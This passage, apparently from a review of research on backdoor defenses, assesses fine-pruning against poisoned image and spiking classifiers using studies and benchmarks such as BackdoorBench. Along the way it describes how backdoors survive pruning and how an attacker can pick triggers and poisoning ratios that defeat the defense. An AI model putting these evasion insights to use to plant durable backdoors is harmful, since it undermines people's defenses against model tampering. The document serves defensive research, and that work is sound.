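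Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NNoculation*, list only one restrictive assumption for fine-pruning, that a few dedicated neurons encode the backdoor. This assumption fails when clean inputs also use those neurons. The team, which included all three researchers who introduced fine-pruning, found several BadNets in which clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons. Pruning those neurons caused large drops in clean accuracy that retraining could not recover.

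A defender with such a network can either stay within the accuracy limit and leave the backdoor in place, or prune the shared neurons and permanently damage the classifier. Veldanda and colleagues therefore dropped pruning from their own defense. They retrain the network on clean images and on copies with some pixels replaced by random noise, using the highest learning rate that keeps the loss of clean accuracy within a limit.

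In one example, the backdoored network started at 91.34% clean accuracy and was allowed to lose up to 3 points. Retraining at a learning rate of 0.001 left accuracy above 92% at every noise level. The researchers chose a rate of 0.004 with noise in 60% of the pixels, which lowered accuracy to 88.46%, because they wanted to push the weights away from those the attacker had chosen. Across BadNets that defeated existing defenses, this retraining left attack success between about 0% and 43%.

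### Active neurons that the ordinary task can spare

Wang and colleagues also tried fine-pruning on a BadNet that recognizes 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They report that the network's performance dropped rapidly, but give no accuracy figures and do not say what happened to the attack. On its own, this is weak evidence, since a small network may have few channels that can be removed without hurting performance.

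Their measurements of neuron activity are more informative. In each of six backdoored networks, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activation. The top 1% were enough for the attack to work even with every other neuron in that layer set to zero. The table shows the average activation of those neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images.

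| Network | Clean images | Triggered images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.74 | 4.0 |
| German traffic signs | 42.86 | 304.05 | 7.1 |
| YouTube faces | 137.21 | 1,172.29 | 8.5 |
| Celebrity faces | 5.38 | 25.88 | 4.8 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2.14 | 17.11 | 8.0 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 1.20 | 13.97 | 11.6 |

The trigger raised these neurons' activity sharply, but clean images activated them too. The activations are averages, so some of the neurons may have been silent on clean images, and the averages don't show how active the rest of the layer was. The clearest case is the YouTube network, whose layer has only 160 neurons. The top 1% is one or two neurons, and at least one of them must have responded to clean faces.

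A neuron can be active on clean inputs without being essential to the ordinary task. Wang and colleagues showed this by reconstructing the trigger and pruning the neurons that responded most to it, instead of those least active on clean inputs. In all four BadNets, including the one for traffic signs, removing at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut attack success below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Pruning that layer could therefore remove the backdoor, given a good enough estimate of the trigger. Average clean activation may have been a poor guide to which neurons to remove.

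The choice of layer also mattered. When they pruned the second-to-last layer of the YouTube network, clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time attack success reached 1.6%. They attribute this to the layer's small size, which left clean and backdoor neurons heavily mixed. A defender who sees accuracy fall sharply when pruning one layer might therefore do better pruning another, but without the trigger she cannot confirm that the backdoor is gone.

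Fine-tuning also did not easily remove these backdoors, even though their neurons were active on clean images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each network for one epoch on clean images, using the full training set for the celebrity network and a 10% sample for the others. Attack success stayed above 93% in all four BadNets. It was still 95.10% in the YouTube network, whose trigger was a white square, whereas fine-tuning alone had eliminated the 2018 sunglasses backdoor in a network of the same design. The 2018 fine-tuning ran until the network converged, so Wang and colleagues' shorter training may explain part of the difference.

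### Overlap in other kinds of network

The pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues produces this overlap deliberately, but ordinary poisoning can also produce it, as in the sunglasses network.

In July 2026, *Temporal Poisoning* reported the same failure of the stopping rule in spiking networks. It tested two network designs on each of three datasets, with three training runs for each of these six cases. It ranked neurons by their firing rate on 2,000 clean samples and stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points.

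In three cases, attack success did not change. In the others, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points. Those drops varied too much between training runs for a defender to rely on them. The paper attributes this to the backdoor using neurons that clean inputs also activate. The results are consistent with that explanation, but failed pruning alone can't establish where a backdoor is.

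The test left out fine-tuning, so it shows that the pruning defense failed, not that fine-pruning did. According to the paper, fine-tuning should restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. That may be right, but in the 2018 speech experiments, fine-tuning after pruning stopped an attack that pruning alone had not stopped.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Neurons for ordinary features can also make a network vulnerable without poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied fixed changes to an input that make a normally trained network choose a particular class, even though a person would still recognize the original. They found 315 of these weaknesses, which they call natural backdoors, in 56 models downloaded from the internet. One image classifier assigned 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same class when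 a patch covered 0.9% of each picture.

They applied fine-pruning to models trained on CIFAR-10, keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%, and then searched the pruned models for natural backdoors. Patches worked as well as before pruning. Changes to an image's overall style worked slightly less well on most models, and the drop was larger on one.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors to simple visual features the network learned from normal data. They built triggers to work on three models, then tried them on other models trained on the same dataset. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, even on models with different designs. If a patch exploits features that many networks learn from the same clean images, we have no reason to expect its effect to depend on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.

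This finding complicates tests of a repaired network. Suppose a defender fine-prunes a suspicious model, then searches for triggers with a tool and finds a small patch that works 90% of the time. The attacker's backdoor may have survived, or the patch may be a natural backdoor that a clean model would also have. A researcher who knows the original trigger can test it directly to tell the two apart. A defender who doesn't know it could run the same search on a clean model for the same task, if she has one.

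Either kind of weakness can be dangerous, because someone with access to the model could find and use the patch. So fine-pruning should not count as protection against triggers in general, even when it removes the one the attacker planted. Tao and colleagues had more success retraining a model on correctly labeled images containing patches they had generated. This lowered the success rate of patch triggers from 94.99% to 26.93%, and clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%.

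### Warning signs in the pruning curve

A defender can plot clean accuracy against the number of channels removed. In the 2018 experiments on ordinary attacks, accuracy stayed close to its original level until pruning had removed at least 68% of the layer's channels. If the drop in accuracy exceeds her limit after she removes 40 of 256 channels, or 16%, she has to stop far earlier than in any of those successful runs. The remaining 216 channels could easily include those that carry the backdoor.

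If accuracy on clean images drops early in pruning, the pruning may have achieved little, but the drop is not evidence of a backdoor. A compact network, too few clean images for deciding when to stop, or a poor choice of layer can produce the same curve. The defender can rule out some of these causes by repeating the measurement with more clean images or on a different layer. If accuracy still drops early, she should not assume that pruning has made the network safe. Published results should include the number of channels removed, because the final accuracy doesn't show whether pruning stopped early.

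A smooth accuracy curve during pruning does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In the pruning-aware face network, a defender could remove about 84% of the channels without affecting accuracy or the attack. The curve would look at least as reassuring as one from a network where pruning had removed the backdoor.

Inputs that arrive after deployment can provide evidence of the backdoor that is missing from clean validation data. Veldanda and colleagues run the original and repaired networks side by side and set aside any input for which the two predictions differ. Because both networks have similar accuracy on clean inputs, the researchers expect many of these differences to come from triggered inputs. This works only if the repair has already weakened the backdoor.

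Raising an alarm when the original and fine-pruned versions disagree would have helped little with the sunglasses network, whose backdoor survived fine-pruning. Attack success fell only from 99.98% to 95.97%, so the two versions would disagree on about 4% of triggered faces. Their error rates on clean faces were 2.11% and 2.82%, so they could disagree on as many as 4.9% of those. A face with the trigger might be no more likely to raise an alarm than one without it.

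## How large benchmarks have scored fine-pruning

The 2018 experiments and Veldanda and Garg's tests on nine networks led to nearly opposite conclusions about fine-pruning, partly because the two teams chose different networks to attack. Benchmarks test many defenses against many attacks under the same rules, so they give a better idea of how often a defense works.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022 and extended it in 2024. Both versions include fine-pruning.

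| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks evaluated | 8 | 12 (20 available in the code) |
| Defenses evaluated | 9 | 16 (32 available in the code) |
| Datasets | 4 | The same 4 |
| Network architectures | 5 | 4 |
| Poisoning ratios | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | The same 5 |
| Attack-defense pairs | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images), GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of objects).

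The 8,000 pairs include 800 with an attack but no defense. The 2024 version omits about a quarter of the 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 evaluations needed to test every combination, which may be partly because some defenses need batch normalization and two of the four architectures lack it. Comparing defenses by their average scores across the benchmark could therefore mislead if they weren't tested on the same cases.

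To test fine-pruning, Wu and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data. They pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by 10% of its original value, so a classifier that started at 93.7% could drop to about 84.3%. This limit was much more generous than the 4% used in 2018. They then fine-tuned for 100 epochs, or 200 on Tiny ImageNet. The pruning rule relies on clean accuracy, unlike the ANP threshold that Xu and colleagues criticized in their 2026 audit of the benchmark.

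Wu and colleagues kept each defense's settings fixed across cases instead of searching for the best ones. They argue that scores from an extensive search would mean little in practice, because nobody could tell a defender how to find those settings. Fixed settings make the benchmark more realistic, but a defense may score badly on a dataset that its settings don't suit.

Abad and colleagues criticize BackdoorBench for covering few defenses and a limited range of threat models.

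### The defense effectiveness rate

The 2024 version adds a score that combines attack success and clean accuracy, the defense effectiveness rate (DER). If A is the attack success rate and C is clean accuracy, both written as fractions, then

DER = [max(0, A_before − A_after) − max(0, C_before − C_after) + 1] / 2

Zhu and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023. In one of their tests on German traffic signs, a network with a Blended backdoor had an attack success rate of 99.67% before fine-pruning and 56.79% afterward. Clean accuracy rose from 97.97% to 98.31%, so the accuracy term is zero:

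DER = (0.4288 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.714

A defense that does nothing scores (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, so fine-pruning's score of 0.714 is less than halfway from doing nothing to a perfect score. The attack still worked more than half the time.

A defense that lowers both attack success and clean accuracy by 30 points also scores 0.5. A defense that leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the attack stronger gets the same score, because the formula counts any increase in attack success as zero.

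The highest possible DER depends on how often the attack succeeded before the defense was applied. In the 2018 speech experiment, fine-pruning cut attack success from 77% to 2% and clean accuracy by 0.2 points, for a DER of 0.874 out of a possible 0.885. On traffic signs, it cut attack success from 99.1% to 28.8% without lowering clean accuracy, for a DER of 0.852. The two scores are close even though the traffic-sign attack still succeeded much more often than the speech attack.

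### Results for individual attacks

The table gives attack success rates for the PreAct-ResNet18 architecture. The traffic-sign rows come from the same 2023 tests, in which the defender had 5% of the training data. The CIFAR-10 row comes from Wu and colleagues' published BackdoorBench results.

| Dataset and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | DER of fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
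| Traffic signs, BadNets, one target class | 95.0% | 45.8% | 0.0% | 0.975 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets, a different target for each class | 92.3% | 42.0% | 0.5% | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 99.7% | 94.1% | 56.8% | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, one target class | 95.0% | 1.5% | 57.1% | 0.689 |

On traffic signs, fine-pruning beat fine-tuning alone against all three attacks and practically eliminated both BadNets backdoors. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning alone nearly eliminated a BadNets backdoor, while fine-pruning left it working on 57.1% of triggered images. The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with the 2018 argument that pruning and fine-tuning complement each other.

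A defender could not have seen the difference from clean accuracy. Fine-pruning raised clean accuracy slightly in all three traffic-sign networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.01 points, compared with 1.36 points for fine-tuning alone.

The CIFAR-10 result is also unusual for the benchmark. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, Wu and colleagues found that most defenses scored well against BadNets, but most scored poorly against Blended on all four datasets. Blended is therefore a better test of a defense, even though it is nearly as old as BadNets. Most defenses also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet.

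### Why more poisoning can help the defender

An attacker who poisons more of the training data usually gets a stronger backdoor. Wu and colleagues tested whether this still holds after a defense, using CIFAR-10 and all five poisoning ratios. After fine-pruning, attack success first rose with the poisoning ratio, then fell sharply. Fine-tuning alone and two other defenses that include fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

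At the low end of the curve, a poisoning ratio of 0.1% is only 50 images on CIFAR-10, so the backdoor may be weak before the defender does anything.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the fall at the high end occurs because heavy poisoning leaves the network with more to learn from clean data. They compared two networks attacked with the label-consistent method, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Before fine-tuning, the network with 5% poisoning correctly classified 99% of the defender's clean images, and the one with 10% poisoning 92%. Fine-tuning had more errors to correct in the second network, so it could change the weights more. It also changed the neurons' average activations on triggered images much more.

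This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning is weak because a network that already fits clean data well receives only small gradients. It is also consistent with the one success among Veldanda and Garg's nine networks. That network had correctly labeled poisoned examples too and started with unusually low clean accuracy.

But the label-consistent attack may be a special case. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, 10% of the training set. If the ratio refers to the whole training set, an attacker who poisons 10% puts the trigger on every image of the target class. The network then never sees a clean example of that class during training, which could by itself explain most of the drop to 92%. BadNets and Blended draw their poisoned images from many classes, so they would not have this problem. The detailed comparison also used fine-tuning alone, so it is only indirect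 evidence about fine-pruning.

The pattern is unlikely to be noise. Wu and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiments with five random seeds and found nearly the same trends, with mostly small differences between runs. They also saw the pattern in other architectures, though not for every combination of attack and defense.

Testing fine-pruning at only one poisoning ratio can therefore be misleading. A 10% ratio, for example, may be one of the easiest cases for the defense, even if the tester chose it expecting the hardest.

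### A comparison with much less clean data

Dunnett and colleagues used the BackdoorBench code for their 2024 survey, but varied how much clean data the defender had. They combined eight attacks, three datasets, four convolutional architectures and three poisoning ratios (1%, 5% and 10%) into 288 attack scenarios. They tested 16 defenses against these scenarios, giving the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeating each test with ten random selections of images. They ran 122,236 experiments in total.

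These amounts mean different things on different datasets:

| Dataset | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class | BackdoorBench's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| German traffic signs | 86 | 430 | 4,300 | 1,960 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The stopping rule barely works with 20 images. If the defender sets aside 10 of them for it, two extra mistakes always exceed the 10% limit. Dunnett and colleagues also used this limit.

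They measured attack success directly and used two ratios for accuracy:

- **Accuracy reduction ratio:** (C_before − C_after) / C_before, the share of clean accuracy that the defense costs.
- **Recovery difference ratio:** (C_before − R_after) / C_before, where R is robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network classifies correctly.

Lower is better for both. Dividing by the original accuracy makes datasets easier to compare, since a five-point loss matters more for a classifier that starts at 58% than for one that starts at 94%.

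No other pruning method improved on fine-pruning's median results. Some reduced clean accuracy less, but none of these also had a lower median attack success rate. ANP came close, as did BNP, CLP and NPD, which search for backdoor channels in other ways. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim.

This is a good result for fine-pruning as a complete procedure, but it does not show that average activation is the best way to choose channels. Dunnett and colleagues class fine-pruning as a pruning method, although it also fine-tunes the network. Many of the methods it was compared with only remove or mask channels, so fine-tuning may account for some of fine-pruning's advantage.

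Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to a low level in a typical run, but the backdoor remained strong in a substantial minority of runs. BNP and CLP had the same problem.

Two newer fine-tuning methods were more consistent. At each step, FT-SAM, from Zhu and colleagues, searches for the small change in the weights that most increases the loss on clean images, then trains the network to keep the loss low despite that change. It allows larger changes to larger weights, and neurons that react strongly to the trigger tend to have large weights. SAU changes clean images until the original network and the one under repair give the same wrong answer, then trains the one under repair not to give it. The changed images substitute for the triggered images that the defender lacks.

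Both methods had lower and less variable attack success rates than plain fine-tuning, but they lost more clean accuracy. Fine-tuning methods in general lost more accuracy than pruning methods when clean data was scarce. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a network can fit a few images without staying accurate on others.

How well the defenses worked depended heavily on the type of attack. Blended and SSBA, which uses a nearly invisible trigger that differs for each image, were the hardest to remove. Most defenses had widely varying results against BadNets, which surprised the researchers because BadNets is the oldest attack.

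Unlike Wu and colleagues, Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning ratio made little difference to most defenses. The two findings may be compatible, because the survey left out the two lowest ratios and pooled results over many attacks, datasets and architectures. This could hide a rise and fall that occurs only for some of them.

### Recovery accuracy

Dunnett and colleagues call robust accuracy "recovery accuracy". It can stay low even after a defense stops the attack, because the trigger may still distort the features the network computes. Removing channels or fine-tuning on a few images can also make the network less accurate, with or without a trigger.

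The fine-pruned CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table had a recovery accuracy of 41.62%, compared with an original clean accuracy of 91.32%. Its recovery difference ratio is therefore (91.32 − 41.62) / 91.32, or 54.4%. Most of that drop comes from the surviving backdoor, since the attack still worked on 57.1% of triggered images.

Dunnett and colleagues often found recovery worse than the attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy would suggest, so a surviving backdoor does not explain many of the other failures. FT-SAM and SAU also had inconsistent recovery, despite their low attack success rates. Of the surveyed methods, only SAU had its recovery measured in the paper that introduced it.

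Wu and colleagues saw a related pattern across datasets. The share of triggered inputs classified as neither the attacker's class nor the true one rose with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, a network that no longer responds to the trigger can still assign the input to many other wrong classes.

BackdoorBench's second combined score, the robust improvement rate, uses the DER formula but replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy. A defense that does nothing again scores 0.5.

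### The 2025 comparison

In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) used the same 288 scenarios to test a new pruning method, IMS. IMS looks for a set of channels whose removal stops the backdoor but preserves the ordinary task. It also removes the channels that only the ordinary task needs and tests whether the network still responds to a simulated trigger. Channels that both tasks need stay in place throughout.

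The table gives median results as percentages, and lower is better throughout.

| Clean images per class | Measure | Fine-pruning | ANP | IMS | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success rate | 29.5 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Accuracy reduction ratio | 3.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 | Recovery difference ratio | 66.5 | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 10 | Attack success rate | 6.0 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
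| 10 | Accuracy reduction ratio | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | Recovery difference ratio | 56.1 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| 100 | Attack success rate | 12.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Accuracy reduction ratio | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Recovery difference ratio | 36.7 | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 37.1 |

Fine-pruning had a lower median attack success rate than all five older pruning methods in the comparison, whatever the amount of clean data. IMS did better on both attack success and recovery, so the 2024 finding that no other pruning method improved on fine-pruning now needs qualification. However, IMS reduced clean accuracy more. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal, but with two images per class the median loss was 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for fine-pruning.

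With 100 images per class, FT-SAM beat fine-pruning on all three measures, so these figures give a defender with that much data little reason to choose fine-pruning. With two images per class, the choice is harder because FT-SAM left a much weaker backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by about a fifth, which might make the classifier useless.

The recovery figures for fine-pruning are poor at every level. With ten images per class, a classifier that started at 90% clean accuracy and had the median recovery ratio would correctly classify about 40% of triggered inputs, even though the median attack success rate was only 6.0%. The two medians may come from different runs, so they do not describe any single network, but a reader who saw only the 6.0% would expect far better recovery.

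Fine-pruning's median attack success rate also rose from 6.0% to 12.4% when the defender had 100 images per class instead of ten. More clean data should not make a defense worse. Fine-tuning on more images may have restored channels that support both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which would fit the smaller loss of clean accuracy and Lin and colleagues' warning that fine-tuning can bring a backdoor back. The heavy tail may also explain the increase. If many runs end with attack success near zero and many others near 100%, a small change in the proportion of each can shift the median considerably.

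### Why a good median can hide frequent failures

Suppose a researcher fine-prunes ten backdoored networks and measures these attack success rates, which are invented:

1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 8%, 60%, 90%, 97%, 99%

The median is 6%, halfway between 4% and 8%, which is the same as fine-pruning's median with ten images per class. But the mean is 36.5%, and the backdoor still works most of the time in four of the ten networks. If those four had ended at 9% instead, the median would still be 6%, because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are.

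A defender has one network and, without triggered inputs, can't tell where in the distribution it falls. Dunnett and colleagues point out that she therefore can't tune a defense's settings to shorten the tail either.

Published evaluations would be more useful if they reported how often a defense fails as well as its median result. With the 20% threshold that Veldanda and Garg used, the defense in this example fails on 40% of networks. A user choosing a defense for a safety-critical classifier would probably care more about that failure rate than about the 6% median.

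Even a failure rate depends on the mix of cases in the benchmark. Dunnett and colleagues gave each of their eight attacks the same number of scenarios, but a real attacker who expects fine-pruning can pick Blended over an attack that is easier to remove. He can also avoid poisoning so much data that fine-tuning becomes more effective. Against such an attacker, the results for the hardest attacks are a better guide than the median over all eight.
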